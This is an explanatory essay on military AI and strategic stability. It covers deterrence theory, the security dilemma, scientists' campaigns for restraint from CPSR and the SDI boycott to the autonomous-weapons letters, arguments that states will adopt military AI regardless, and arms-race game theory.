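# Military AI, scientists' calls for restraint, and strategic stability

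## Military AI, arms races and strategic stability explained

Military AI is any use of artificial intelligence by armed forces, from scheduling spare parts to choosing missile targets. In 2015, thousands of researchers signed an open letter against an arms race in AI weapons. Scientists have continued to ask governments not to weaponize AI, but governments have had their own reasons to do so. The outcome matters for the risk of nuclear war because several of the states involved have nuclear weapons, and AI may change how safe each of them feels from the others.

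American strategists developed most of the vocabulary for that last worry in the late 1950s and the 1960s for bombers and missiles. Analysts now apply it to software, where it fits some things better than others.

### What armed forces use AI for

In intelligence analysis, software sorts satellite images, intercepted messages and radar tracks, and a person reads the result. Mistakes usually cause no immediate harm, because analysts can check the results against other evidence before anyone acts. Accurate software can be a bigger worry, because reliably finding mobile missile launchers in satellite images would make a rival's nuclear forces more vulnerable to attack.

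A decision-support system is a step closer to the use of force, because it proposes targets, assessments or plans to a person who formally decides. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe command software from defence contractors that assigns tasks to drones automatically and proposes "kill chains", the sequences of steps from finding a target to destroying it. The risk is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. An officer who has to clear a hundred proposals in an hour has little time to check each one.

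An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Its operator may not know exactly which target it will strike, or when or where, according to a November 2026 explainer by the Turkish broadcaster A News. A drone that a pilot steers and fires by remote control is not an autonomous weapon, and some autonomous weapons use no AI. An error by an autonomous weapon can kill before anyone notices it. One warhead does limited damage, but a thousand weapons running the same software can make the same mistake at about the same time.

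Armed forces can also use AI to search for flaws in an enemy's networks and break in through them. The victim often can't tell whether the intruder intends to spy or to sabotage, and if the network also carries nuclear orders, the victim has to consider that the intruder may intend to disrupt them.

Nuclear command and control has the least room for error. It consists of the people, sensors, computers and links that warn of attack and carry decisions on nuclear use. Engineers have no data from real nuclear missile attacks to train or test a warning system on, leaders may have only minutes to decide, and a single false alarm could do more harm than any other mistake described above.

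These uses overlap. The US Department of Defense's plan for connecting its sensors, commanders and weapons, called Joint All-Domain Command and Control, has three steps: sense, make sense and act. AI is used mostly in the second step. But Fujimoto and Benz point out that one of the plan's five lines of effort is to integrate nuclear command, control and communications, so a tool first used to sort data for ordinary operations may later inform nuclear decisions too. The danger of such a tool is hard to judge from the label "decision support", because it depends on how close the output is to the use of force and whether anyone has time to catch a mistake.

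### Deterrence and stability

Deterrence means discouraging a rival from attacking by convincing it that the attack would fail or that the punishment would be too great. Nuclear powers deter each other mainly by threatening punishment. That threat depends on a second-strike force, meaning nuclear weapons that can survive an attack and be used to retaliate.

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) argues that when two states can destroy each other, the balance is stable only if neither side's first strike could destroy the other's ability to strike back. He compares the unstable case to a gunfight with revolvers. Either man can kill the other, but the one who shoots first may survive, so each has a reason to draw first.

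Simple counts of weapons are therefore misleading. Two hundred bombers safe from attack may be worth as much as 2,000 with a one-in-ten chance of survival. Counterforce weapons, which are meant for the enemy's nuclear forces, give their owner a reason to shoot first, while weapons useful only against cities, horrible as they are, do not. Schelling even suggested that Americans should hope there was no way to solve the problem of detecting submarines, although the US Navy was working hard to find one.

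Strategists have never agreed on one definition of strategic stability, as the 2026 essay *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* recounts. A workable definition combines crisis stability, in which rivals have little incentive to strike first during a confrontation, with arms-race stability, in which they have little incentive to build more or newer weapons in peacetime in case a rival does.

Restraining an arms race does not always make a first strike harder. In an example from Schelling, a state needs 100 missiles left after a surprise attack to punish the attacker, and each attacking missile has a 50 per cent chance of destroying its target. If the defender starts with 200 missiles, the attacker needs just over 200. If the defender has 400, the attacker needs more than 800, and against 800 it needs more than 2,400. A build-up on both sides can therefore make a first strike harder, and a treaty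 that cuts both sides to small numbers can make it easier. Schelling called this much too specialised to be a strong argument for arms races, which seems right, partly because the result depends on accuracy. If the chance of a kill rises from 50 to 90 per cent, an attacker facing 800 missiles needs fewer than 800 of its own, instead of more than 2,400.

How much such changes matter depends on how stable the nuclear balance is, which strategists have long disputed. Wohlstetter argued in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1959) that the balance was precarious and that deterrence would take sustained effort. Others thought that a few surviving weapons were terrifying enough to deter an attack, and that once both sides had them almost nothing could upset the balance. A modest gain in finding or hitting missiles could change a lot if Wohlstetter was right, but would change little on the other view.

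### The security dilemma

A state that only wants to be left alone may still join an arms race. The standard explanation, from the political scientist Robert Jervis, is the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe, so they respond in kind. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, used the British navy as an example. Britain needed a fleet large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but such a fleet could also cut off other countries' trade or raid their colonies. Germany had reason to worry about it whatever the British intended. British assurances could not have settled the matter, because no government can bind its successors to its present good intentions.

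Jervis argued that the dilemma's severity depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage, and on whether others can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. A state that can buy arms plainly useless for attack can make itself safer without frightening its neighbours. He also split the question of advantage in two. The first part is whether a dollar spent on defence offsets a dollar spent on offence. If it does, arms races tend to die down, because each reply can be smaller than the move that provoked it. The second part, which governs what happens in a crisis, is whether it is better to strike or to wait, given the forces already in place.

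Governments act on their beliefs about these things, which can be badly wrong. By his account, both sides in 1914 thought that whoever moved first would gain an insurmountable advantage, but trenches and machine guns gave the advantage to the defender. If they had known this would happen, they would have rushed to their own trenches instead of into enemy territory.

Governments have to guess a lot about what a rival's military AI can do and how it will be used. A satellite can photograph a missile silo but not a model's abilities, and the same program can find a launcher for a defender or an attacker. Fujimoto and Benz, following an essay by Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, add that private companies lead AI development, whereas governments led nuclear development. They also say that AI needs less visible facilities and may advance while diplomats are still negotiating over an earlier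 version. All of this makes a government less sure of what its rival has, and a cautious government will tend to assume the rival has more.

### How a confrontation grows

Escalation is a rise in the scale or violence of a conflict. It is deliberate when a leader knowingly chooses it. It is inadvertent when a deliberate act has an escalatory effect that was not intended, for example when an air force bombs a radar to protect its pilots and the radar also serves the enemy's nuclear warning system. It is accidental when nobody in authority chose the act, as when a software fault makes an autonomous drone fire on the wrong ship. A drone that fires on the right ship, on orders, can still cause inadvertent escalation if the ship is carrying nuclear weapons.

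Schelling called both of these unintended kinds "inadvertent war". The causes he listed include false alarms, mechanical failure, panic, mischief, and one side correctly seeing that the other has misread it. He thought the danger probably rose in a crisis, when forces go on alert and everyone has a reason to hurry.

However, governments don't always want to remove that danger. A threat to start an all-out nuclear war is hard to believe, so a government may instead make the more believable threat to begin something that might get out of hand. Schelling imagined a pure case of this, a box with a roulette wheel inside that could set off total war on any given day and that its owner could not stop until the enemy complied. He noted that the more automatic the box is, the less reason the enemy has to test the owner's nerve. This implies that a state might find some loss of human control useful.

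Schelling meant this idea to guide policy. In July 1961, during the Berlin crisis, President Kennedy read a memo in which Schelling advised that any use of nuclear weapons should serve bargaining rather than the destruction of targets. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* compares the memo with *Strategy and Arms Control*, which Schelling wrote with Morton Halperin at about the same time, and finds the two hard to reconcile. The book describes arms control as cooperation between enemies to make war less likely, cheaper to prepare for and less violent if it comes. Its premise was that the superpowers were "to some extent trapped by our military technology".

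### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

Schelling (1958) provides the basic model of how technology can trap two governments that both prefer peace. The paper, *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, was written for the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, and became a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*. In the chapter, a householder goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave quietly, but either may shoot for fear that the other is about to.

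Some illustrative numbers (not Schelling's) show how this works between states. Peace costs 0. Suffering a first strike costs 100. Striking first costs 40, mostly from whatever retaliation gets through, and it averts the enemy's strike. Call the chance that the enemy will attack *p*. Then:

- waiting has an expected loss of 100 × *p*;
- striking has a loss of 40, whatever *p* is.

A state that minimises its expected loss strikes once *p* rises above 40 per cent. Schelling's general formula gives the same threshold. The state attacks when the odds that the enemy will strike exceed 40 to 60, the ratio of the loss from attacking by mistake (40) to the loss from wrongly failing to attack (100 − 40 = 60).

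Suppose a new technology, such as better tracking of the enemy's missiles, reduces the loss from striking first to 20. The threshold for striking then falls to 20 per cent, even though neither side has become more hostile. In a crisis where each side puts the chance of an attack through malice, panic or error at 30 per cent, both would have waited before the change, but both now have reason to strike. Because each side knows this about the other, the 30 per cent estimate is now too low, and an attack is close to certain.

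The danger is not much smaller if only one side has the technology. Its rival's threshold is still 40 per cent, but the rival can do the same calculation, see that an attack is coming and have every reason to strike first. Schelling concluded that a state can gain by visibly reducing its own capacity for surprise, or even by paying for its enemy's warning system. A secure second-strike force raises the threshold. If enough submarines would survive a first strike to inflict a loss of 95 on the attacker, the threshold is 95 per cent, and hardly any scare will make an attack seem that likely.

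Schelling found that when two calculating players both know the basic probabilities, worrying about each other's worries does not turn a small suspicion into a large one. He had set out to find such a "multiplier". Instead he found a threshold for the chance of irrational attack, below which the second-guessing adds nothing and above which both players attack. In his example the threshold was 50 per cent. A 20 per cent chance of irrational attack on each side changed nobody's choice, while an 80 per cent chance on each side made attack the better choice for both.

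The spiral returns when players are nervous or rely on imperfect warning. Any warning system can miss a real attack or raise a false alarm, and for a given budget, guarding against one error makes the other more likely. A state that grows more afraid will usually accept more false alarms. That makes it more likely to attack by mistake, which gives its rival reason to accept more false alarms too. Both end up worse off than if they had agreed on systems less prone to false alarms, but Schelling saw that such a deal would be hard to enforce, because inspectors cannot observe how long an officer will wait to be sure. Better equipment doesn't reliably fix this, because some improvements would lead each side to tolerate more false alarms than before.

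### What the model leaves out

The largest omission is politics. Setting the loss from peace at 0 assumes that both sides accept the current situation. If a government expects a loss of 10 from peace, because it is slowly losing something it values, it strikes when it puts the chance of being attacked at about 33 per cent, even with the original loss of 40 from striking. Good relations reduce the danger. Britain and France both have nuclear weapons, but a lower threshold between them would alarm nobody, because neither expects the other to attack.

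*Strategic Stability and Its Limits* raises this objection to the whole tradition. Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor surprised the US Navy tactically, but it followed American demands that both governments knew made war very likely. Britain and France ran the most intense arms race of the mid-nineteenth century but did not fight each other. Most historians now attribute the war of 1914 to deliberate political choices, not mobilisation timetables. These cases are good evidence that weapons rarely cause wars by themselves, but weaker evidence that weapons make no difference once politics has produced a crisis, which is the situation the model describes. History also provides little evidence about crises between nuclear powers, since there have been few of them.

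The model also allows only two moves, strike or wait. Real governments can disperse their forces, hide them, send messages or stall. The model has two players, while the United States must now consider both Russia and China. Schelling himself noted that the possibility of attack from elsewhere weakens the case for any two rivals to relax their alerts. The model also leaves out enemy deaths and a leader's horror at starting a nuclear war.

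It also treats the costs as known. No government could say with confidence that a new tracking system had cut the cost of striking first from 40 to 20, especially if the system had never been used against a real enemy. This doubt should make the system's owner hesitate, but the rival can't inspect the software and may feel obliged to plan as if it works.

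## The scientists' case for restraint

Computer scientists objected to military uses of their work long before 2015. In 1981 a few researchers at Xerox's laboratory in Palo Alto, California, started a mailing list about nuclear war, which grew into Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR). The group mostly argued that military computers would fail. By 2015 AI researchers were warning of nearly the opposite problem, that weapons would work well enough for everybody to want them.

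### The campaigns of the 1980s

In 1983 the US government launched two programmes that became CPSR's main targets. The Strategic Computing Initiative paid for AI research, and its first plan included an autonomous vehicle, an electronic assistant for pilots and a battle-management system for aircraft-carrier groups. The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), or "Star Wars", was President Reagan's plan to destroy Soviet nuclear missiles in flight.

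CPSR's members debated whether to call such systems immoral or unworkable, as Finn and DuPont recount in *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism* (2020). Brian Cantwell Smith, the first president, wanted to focus on technical arguments. In 1984 he, Severo Ornstein and Lucy Suchman wrote that AI, like all software, may act inappropriately in unanticipated situations, and that nobody should use it for decisions where a mistake could be devastating. This argument was much narrower than the group's general unease about military money for AI, since a programmer could accept it and still write logistics software for the army.

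David Parnas made the technical case in most detail. He had worked on software for military aircraft for more than eight years and had no objection to weapons research as such. In June 1985 he resigned from a panel advising the SDI office on computing and submitted eight essays, published together as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985).

Parnas argued that software is harder to test than the products of older kinds of engineering. A bridge bends slightly more under a slightly heavier load, so engineers can test a few loads and trust their calculations for the rest. A tiny change in a program's input can send it down a path that nobody has examined, and a large program has far too many paths to check. Programmers cope by testing software in realistic conditions and repairing it in use. Parnas mentioned debugging notes on the walls of trucks that had carried computers in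 Vietnam. Neither method would work for missile defence, because its designers could not know what enemy warheads and decoys would look like until the attack came, the attacker might already have disabled part of the network, and the war would be over before anyone could correct the code. Even if the software were correct, nobody would have good grounds to trust it.

Others thought he had judged an undeveloped concept too hastily, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Doubting Consultant Quits 'Star Wars' Panel*. His argument still applies to nuclear warning systems, whose designers have no real attacks to learn from. It applies less to small attack drones, because an army can use them in battle, see how they fail and fix the software the following week.

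Faculty at Cornell and the University of Illinois organised a boycott of funding from the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), whose office had begun recruiting academics in the spring of 1985 and had received about 3,000 inquiries. Signatories pledged "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds". They argued, in an extract published by the American Physical Society, that participation would lend a university's name to a dubious programme and help it win money from Congress. Physics Today reported that 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed by 13 May 1986. The Los Angeles Times article *Scientists' 'Star Wars' Protests Not Likely to Cripple Program* reported that the signatories included 57 per cent of the faculty in the country's top 20 physics departments.

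Neither side expected the boycott to stop SDI, though critics of the programme hoped it would slow funding. Charles reported in *Low Profile for SDI Work on Campus* that money continued to reach campuses, including Cornell, where an electrical engineer used it to study how semiconductor crystals grow. Such research can seem harmless to the person doing it, whatever the purpose of the programme funding it. The boycott also divided people who shared its aims. Jack Ruina had deep concerns about SDI's goals, but in *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom* he urged extreme caution about restraining university research or pressuring colleagues.

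According to Finn and DuPont, the government spent $22 billion on SDI over eight years. It never deployed the shield, but it is hard to say how much the scientists contributed to that outcome, since the Cold War was ending at the same time. The Strategic Computing Initiative had broad support among computer scientists and cost about $1 billion over ten years. CPSR's membership peaked at 3,100 in 1988–89 and was down to 1,800 by 1995, after the fear of nuclear war had faded and the group had turned to privacy and civil liberties.

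### What scientists asked for from 2015 to 2018

In July 2015, at an AI conference in Buenos Aires, Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales announced an open letter on autonomous weapons. GBH (2015) reported that the letter was Russell's idea. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, hosted the text as its *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015).

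The signatories asked for "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". They exempted cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones for which humans choose the targets. They presumably meant "offensive" to exclude guns that shoot down incoming missiles, but the letter defines neither that word nor "meaningful". The ban would not have covered AI for logistics, intelligence analysis or decision support. The signatories also thought AI could make battlefields safer, especially for civilians, without creating new tools for killing people.

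Two years later Walsh helped to organise a letter to the states in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN forum for talks on autonomous weapons. The signatories were 116 founders of AI and robotics companies from 26 countries, including Elon Musk, Yoshua Bengio and Demis Hassabis. According to the press release, *Killer robots* (2017), they wanted the UN to ban the weapons. The letter itself, the Future of Life Institute's *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2017), does not contain the word "ban". The founders asked governments to find means to prevent an arms race, protect civilians from misuse and avoid destabilising effects, and offered technical advice. Fortune (2017) pointed out the difference. A government could do what the letter asks by regulating how armed forces use these weapons, without giving them up as a ban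 would require.

The Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (2018) was the first of these texts to commit its signatories. They promised not to take part in or support developing, making, trading or using lethal autonomous weapons. They also asked governments for strong international norms, regulations and laws against these weapons. Conn reported in *About the LAWS Pledge* (2018) that 2,400 individuals and more than 160 companies and organisations, including Google DeepMind, had signed at launch. By August 2026 the total was 5,218.

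As Conn explains it, the pledge does not cover drones under human control or systems that only defend against other weapons. A signatory could therefore build software that proposes human targets, as long as a person authorised each attack. Compliance is also harder to check than it was with the SDI boycott, where accepting a grant from a particular office left a record. A researcher who publishes a better way to recognise vehicles in video may never learn that a weapons maker has used it.

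### The arguments for a ban

The central claim of the 2015 letter was that if any major military power pushes ahead with AI weapons, a global arms race is "virtually inevitable". The signatories didn't explain why, but the security dilemma offers a reason, since rivals can't inspect each other's software. This is also why they wanted an international ban, because a country that held back alone might fall behind. But a ban would be fragile for the same reason, as a single major power that refused to join could restart the race.

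Some scientists who agree with most of the letter now think it is too late for a full ban. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) make this argument in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, presented at a leading machine-learning conference. They would still prefer an international ban on weapons that make lethal decisions without direct human involvement at the moment of firing. But they think the major powers have already committed to autonomous weapons, so their proposals concern how armed forces use them.

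The letter's second argument was that autonomous weapons would spread beyond the major powers. Unlike nuclear weapons, they do not need rare materials or large factories, so the signatories expected them to become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". They predicted that once the major powers were mass-producing these weapons, some would reach the black market, and then terrorists, dictators and warlords seeking to carry out ethnic cleansing.

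The technical side of this prediction looks sound. Simmons-Edler and colleagues give the example of the V-Bat, a drone designed to fly in autonomous swarms. Its onboard computer needs to perform about 100 trillion operations per second, while the American export controls on AI chips that they cite began at 4,800 trillion. Controls designed for data centres therefore do not cover the chips in these weapons. Simmons-Edler and colleagues also cite a count of at least 24 models of loitering munition, a drone that circles an area and then crashes into a target, across 16 countries. Manufacturers and governments are often vague about how autonomous their weapons are, so many of these may have needed a human operator in practice.

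Because the weapons are cheap, the danger is more credible but a ban is harder to enforce. According to the letter, terrorists would get the weapons through mass production by states. A ban that stopped this production would cut off the main supply of good weapons, but an armed group could still build crude ones from commercial drones and free software. A ban might therefore keep the weapons scarcer and cruder for some years, which could save many lives, but it could not prevent them entirely.

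The signatories also wrote that most chemists and biologists have no interest in building chemical or biological weapons and have supported the treaties against them. They thought most AI researchers felt the same way about AI weapons. The comparison holds better for supporting treaties than for refusing to do the work. A chemist usually knows when a project is a nerve agent, but much of the work behind an autonomous weapon is navigation and image recognition, which researchers also develop for delivery robots and cars. A weapons programme can also go ahead without most of the profession, as long as it finds enough people to staff it.

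Their last argument was that AI weapons could damage the field's reputation and provoke a public backlash that would deprive society of AI's benefits. Bengio gave a version of this argument as one of his reasons for signing in 2017. The argument rests partly on professional self-interest, and the letter contains little evidence for it.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues worry at least as much about governments. If armed forces come to depend on machine learning, officials may restrict publication, travel and foreign collaboration, as they once did in nuclear physics. The United States has already barred some Chinese researchers from entering. They compare this with its expulsion of Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist, early in the Cold War, after which he became the father of China's rocket programme. Since the knowledge has already spread around the world, they think such restrictions would harm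 research without keeping the weapons from anyone. They would rather protect trained weapons models and military data, which are scarcer than general know-how.

They want universities to review military money as carefully as many already review money from industry, and to say publicly which projects they will accept. They do not ask universities to refuse all military money, and their request is much milder than the SDI boycott.

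### Lawful machines and more frequent wars

The roboticist Ronald Arkin and others answered the case for a ban by arguing that machines might obey the laws of war better than frightened soldiers do. A soldier who sees a figure in a doorway may have a second to decide whether to risk his life by waiting. A robot has no life to lose, so its commander can order it to hold fire until the figure is clearly armed. It also won't take revenge for a dead friend. If this argument is right, a ban could lead to more civilian deaths.

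The machine does not have to be perfect to improve on real soldiers, who sometimes shoot civilians. But it does have to distinguish a fighter from a farmer, or from a fighter who is surrendering, in places its designers never saw. Its owner must also want it to be careful. A commander can set it to wait for near-certainty or to fire at a vague resemblance, and it can't refuse either setting.

On proliferation, the scientists argue that even if a democracy builds an autonomous weapon that scrupulously follows the laws of war, a warlord who obtains a copy or builds a cheaper version has no reason to keep the restraints. One signatory of the 2018 pledge, whose statement Conn published, accused supporters of the weapons of fantasising about precise strikes on "bad guys", and added that the "rogues" might turn out to include the weapons' original sponsors. Unlike these weapons, human soldiers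 can refuse an order to massacre people. They have often obeyed, but a dictator has to worry that they might refuse.

The pledge also rests on a moral objection that would remain even if the weapons performed better. Its signatories hold that people should never delegate the decision to take a life to a machine, because others, or nobody, would be culpable for the killing. This may persuade someone who thinks a victim is owed a person who can answer for the killing, but it will not persuade someone who cares only about the number of civilian deaths.

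The argument about stability starts from an even larger concession to Arkin's side. The 2015 signatories mentioned in passing, as one of many existing arguments, that replacing soldiers with machines reduces casualties for the owner but lowers the threshold for going to battle. Simmons-Edler and colleagues make this point central to their case. They assume, for the sake of argument, that autonomous weapons comply with basic military ethics and kill no more civilians than conventional forces do. They claim that the world could still end up worse off, because there would be more wars.

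Total deaths are the number of wars multiplied by the average deaths in each. To take hypothetical figures, if machines cut the deaths per war by 40 per cent but the number of wars rose by more than two-thirds, total deaths would increase. More accurate weapons do not necessarily reduce total deaths, because a weapon that replaces soldiers more effectively also makes war easier to start.

An invader that sends machines against a much weaker country loses few soldiers and faces less anger at home. Because the defender cannot put much pressure on the invader by killing its troops, it may turn to terrorism or assassination. Leaders of equally strong countries may be more willing to start small clashes in which only machines are lost, and some of those clashes could grow. Fewer people on the battlefield would also mean fewer witnesses to war crimes.

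There is little direct evidence that reducing the risk to soldiers leads to more wars. The paper cites research suggesting that dominance in a new military technology has not always brought stability and can increase terrorism and low-intensity conflict, but that research is about powerful states in general, not about machines replacing soldiers. Autonomous weapons could also make war less likely. Cheap ones may help a small country defend itself, and may deter an invader that expects to lose its tanks to drones. In Jervis's terms, the effect depends on whether the weapons favour attack or defence, which nobody has settled.

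The paper's main remedy is for armed forces to deploy autonomous weapons only alongside a meaningful number of human soldiers, partly so that an aggressor still suffers casualties. A government that followed this rule would have to expose its own soldiers to danger it could have avoided. Few defence ministers would want to explain that to a soldier's parents, and an aggressor has the least reason to accept the rule.

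They also concede that building fully autonomous weapons for deterrence might become necessary if an aggressive power refused all limits and its own fully autonomous forces became impossible to counter by other means. They regard this as hypothetical and far from certain. A government that already believes it faces such a rival will read the concession as permission, so much of the disagreement is about how likely such a rival is.

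### How many scientists agree

The 2015 letter had 34,378 signatures by May 2026, but most signatories were probably not AI researchers. Tegmark reported in *Open letter on AI weapons* (2015) that at launch the letter had more than 1,700 signatories from AI and robotics and more than 11,000 others. A later copy from Stop Killer Robots (2015), a coalition that campaigns for a ban, lists 2,981 researchers among 20,171 signatories, or about 15 per cent.

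Nearly 3,000 researchers signed, a large number for a specialised field, and they included several past presidents of its professional societies. But a petition counts only those who agree, so it cannot show what share of AI researchers support a ban or what they think about other military work. The SDI boycott was more informative about the level of support, because its organisers could compare the signatures with the staff lists of particular departments. Kerstin Vignard, who wrote about the UN talks in *Manifestos and open letters* (2018), cautioned that not all scientists were convinced of the dangers of autonomous weapons and that those who were convinced had been the most vocal.

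The evidence about public opinion is better. In an Ipsos survey of 28 countries in 2020–21, which Simmons-Edler and colleagues cite, about 61 per cent of adults opposed fully autonomous weapons. India was the only country with a majority in favour.

The Future of Life Institute has since gathered far more signatures for its 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, which had 134,015 by August 2026, according to the institute's website. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. The prohibition would cover military laboratories too, but not the cheap drones that worried people in 2015, because they need far less advanced AI.

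Walsh credited the 2015 letter with pushing autonomous weapons up the UN's agenda and helping to start formal talks. It may well have helped, although informal talks had begun in 2014. Vignard thought scientists were missing a better opportunity at the meetings themselves, which were unusually open to outsiders. Few scientists came to observe, and only a few national delegations included experts in AI or robotics. She warned that diplomats could dismiss letters sent from a distance as advocacy, and wanted researchers to attend and explain what the technology could and could not do.

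## The case that states will adopt military AI regardless

Many strategists think that governments will adopt military AI whether or not scientists attend the UN talks. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Kenneth Payne (2018) of King's College London calls scientists' wish to keep their work apart from military activity "untenable", because their results have so many uses and the research community is scattered. He sees the atomic bomb as a precedent. Some nuclear theorists became ardent opponents of the weapons, but once physicists had worked out the theory, only engineering remained, and enough engineers were willing to do it.

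The claim that states will adopt military AI regardless of calls for restraint is a prediction. Writers often conflate it with the recommendation that states should adopt military AI, but neither implies the other. A pacifist can accept the prediction and still think every government involved is making a terrible mistake, and an official can recommend adoption because she fears it won't happen.

### Reasons to expect adoption

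The prediction that states will adopt military AI rests on the advantage it could give them. Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, compares AI to electricity or the combustion engine because it can improve many different weapons and speed up the fighting. If one army's software finds a target in a minute and the other army's analysts need ten, the slower army will lose guns before it can fire them. Payne thinks even a small lead could be decisive, since a slightly better algorithm may thoroughly beat a slightly worse one. One of his examples is simulated air combat in which an AI system outperformed an experienced military pilot. By contrast, a crude nuclear arsenal like North Korea's can still deter a much stronger enemy. Real wars also depend on ammunition, weather and repairs, so a small lead in software probably matters less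 than it does in a simulator, but a general can't be sure of that in advance.

AI may also make the number of weapons matter more. Since the Second World War, modern armed forces have tended to buy fewer and better weapons, and Horowitz thinks that large numbers of cheap, networked machines could threaten these expensive ones. Remote control limits such a force, because its machines need operators and radio links. In Ukraine, according to Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026), AI-guided drones are increasingly able to choose their own targets when Russian jamming prevents human control. Even an army that would prefer to keep a person in charge of every strike therefore has a reason to build drones that can attack without one.

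Horowitz points out that nearly every kind of government has some reason to want military AI. Elected leaders want fewer of their soldiers to die, while dictators may not trust their soldiers. Countries with plenty of money but few recruits, such as Australia, can buy machines instead.

Governments also have less to invent themselves, because civilian research already supplies much of the technology. Horowitz gives the example of Project Maven, a US programme that analyses drone video using the same kind of image recognition as software that tags holiday photographs.

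Civilian technology makes some military AI close to unavoidable, but governments can still choose whether to automate battle management. Horowitz notes that software for running a whole battle may have no civilian counterpart, and that even image recognition needs extra protection against hacking and deception before an army can rely on it. Governments would have to develop both the software and the protection deliberately, so they could in principle decide not to.

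Governments might agree not to make that choice, but such an agreement would be hard to verify. An MQ-9 Reaper drone would look the same from outside whether a remote pilot or an algorithm flew it. An essay in War on the Rocks (2026) adds that great powers are reluctant to give up the advantages of military AI because nobody knows how useful it will become.

The last step is fear of what a rival is doing in secret, which feeds the security dilemma. Horowitz expects governments to assume the worst, as many Americans did in the late 1950s when they feared a nonexistent "missile gap" with the Soviet Union.

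Horowitz thinks this pressure exists whether AI spreads slowly or quickly. If it spreads slowly, states fear that a rival will gain a lead they can't copy, and if it spreads quickly, they have to hurry to keep up. The pressure seems much weaker in the second case, though, because a country that waits a year can learn from others' mistakes and copy what works easily. Horowitz himself writes that a lead over a fast follower has unclear effects on relative power.

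Armed forces have also been slow to adopt useful technology. The Royal Navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 but used its aircraft mainly as spotters for battleships, and the US and Japanese navies overtook it. In a more recent example from Horowitz, the US Navy bought a refuelling drone instead of an armed drone based on the X-47B, which could take off from and land on a carrier by itself. Military doctrine can also slow adoption. Payne (2015) explains in *Artificial Intelligence versus mission command* that some people see technology as a threat to the British military's philosophy of mission command, which lets subordinates judge for themselves how to carry out a commander's intentions.

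These cases are evidence that armed forces don't adopt every useful weapon as soon as they can. But they lend little support to the scientists' calls for restraint, because the resistance comes mostly from habit and rivalry inside the services, and a bad defeat could end it.

### What governments say

Officials also argue that their own country should adopt military AI. In 2021 the US National Security Commission on AI, which Congress had set up, opposed a ban on autonomous weapons. The US government has since become more emphatic. In January 2026 the Department of War (2026), as the Department of Defense now calls itself, issued a strategy for "Military AI Dominance". Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote in it that AI would redefine military affairs over the next decade and that "this transformation is a race".

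The strategy also created a board that will meet monthly and can waive any requirement that slows the delivery of AI, unless the requirement is set by law, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. Hegseth wouldn't need the board if adoption were strictly inevitable. He presumably thinks that somebody will adopt military AI and wants the United States to do it first.

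British officials have considered dropping the requirement that humans always choose targets. One told the Financial Times that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop", as Semafor reported.

Russian and Chinese leaders have reasoned similarly. President Putin said in 2017 that whoever leads in AI "will become the ruler of the world", though he also mentioned threats that were hard to predict. China's national AI strategy of the same year included a plan to build a "first mover advantage", and its most recent five-year plan calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology. President Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins." These statements concern AI in general, so they are weaker evidence about weapons than Hegseth's strategy. The Chinese government has also warned of strategic miscalculation, escalation and damage to the global strategic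 balance, in a 2021 position paper on regulating military AI that War on the Rocks quotes.

Rivals' adoption of military AI justifies a country in adopting it too only if falling behind would be worse than the dangers of adopting. This is plausible for a country that expects an invasion next year, and much less so for one with no enemies nearby. Even where it is true, the argument shows only that adoption serves that country. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) draws this distinction for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as the most competent humans at every kind of mental work. A nation might have a selfish reason to race for AGI, but for racing to be morally right, its victory would also have to be much better for the world.

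### Two versions of the arms race

Game theory can show more exactly when a government that would like restraint will arm anyway. Suppose two governments each decide whether to arm or hold back, without knowing what the other will do. The table shows how much one government values each outcome in two games, and its rival has the same preferences.

| Outcome for one government | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
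|---|---|---|
| It arms and its rival holds back | 4 | 3 |
| Both hold back | 3 | 4 |
| Both arm | 2 | 2 |
| It holds back and its rival arms | 1 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a government that arms gets 4 points instead of 3 if its rival holds back, and 2 instead of 1 if its rival arms. Both governments therefore arm and get 2 points each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get from mutual restraint. Promising to hold back doesn't change this, because each side would still gain by breaking its promise.

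The stag hunt takes its name from hunters who can catch a stag only together, while each could run off after a hare alone. Here mutual restraint is better than arming alone, so a government that trusts its rival will hold back. Call the chance that the rival holds back *q*. Then:

- holding back is worth 4*q* + 1(1 − *q*) = 1 + 3*q*;
- arming is worth 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*) = 2 + *q*.

Holding back is better if *q* is above 50 per cent. That threshold depends heavily on how bad it is to hold back alone. If that outcome is worth −5 instead of 1, perhaps because it could mean occupation, the government has to be more than 87.5 per cent sure that its rival will also hold back. Two governments that sincerely prefer restraint may therefore both arm out of caution. Even imperfect inspections could help them, by making each more confident of the other's restraint or by giving the victim of cheating time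 to catch up.

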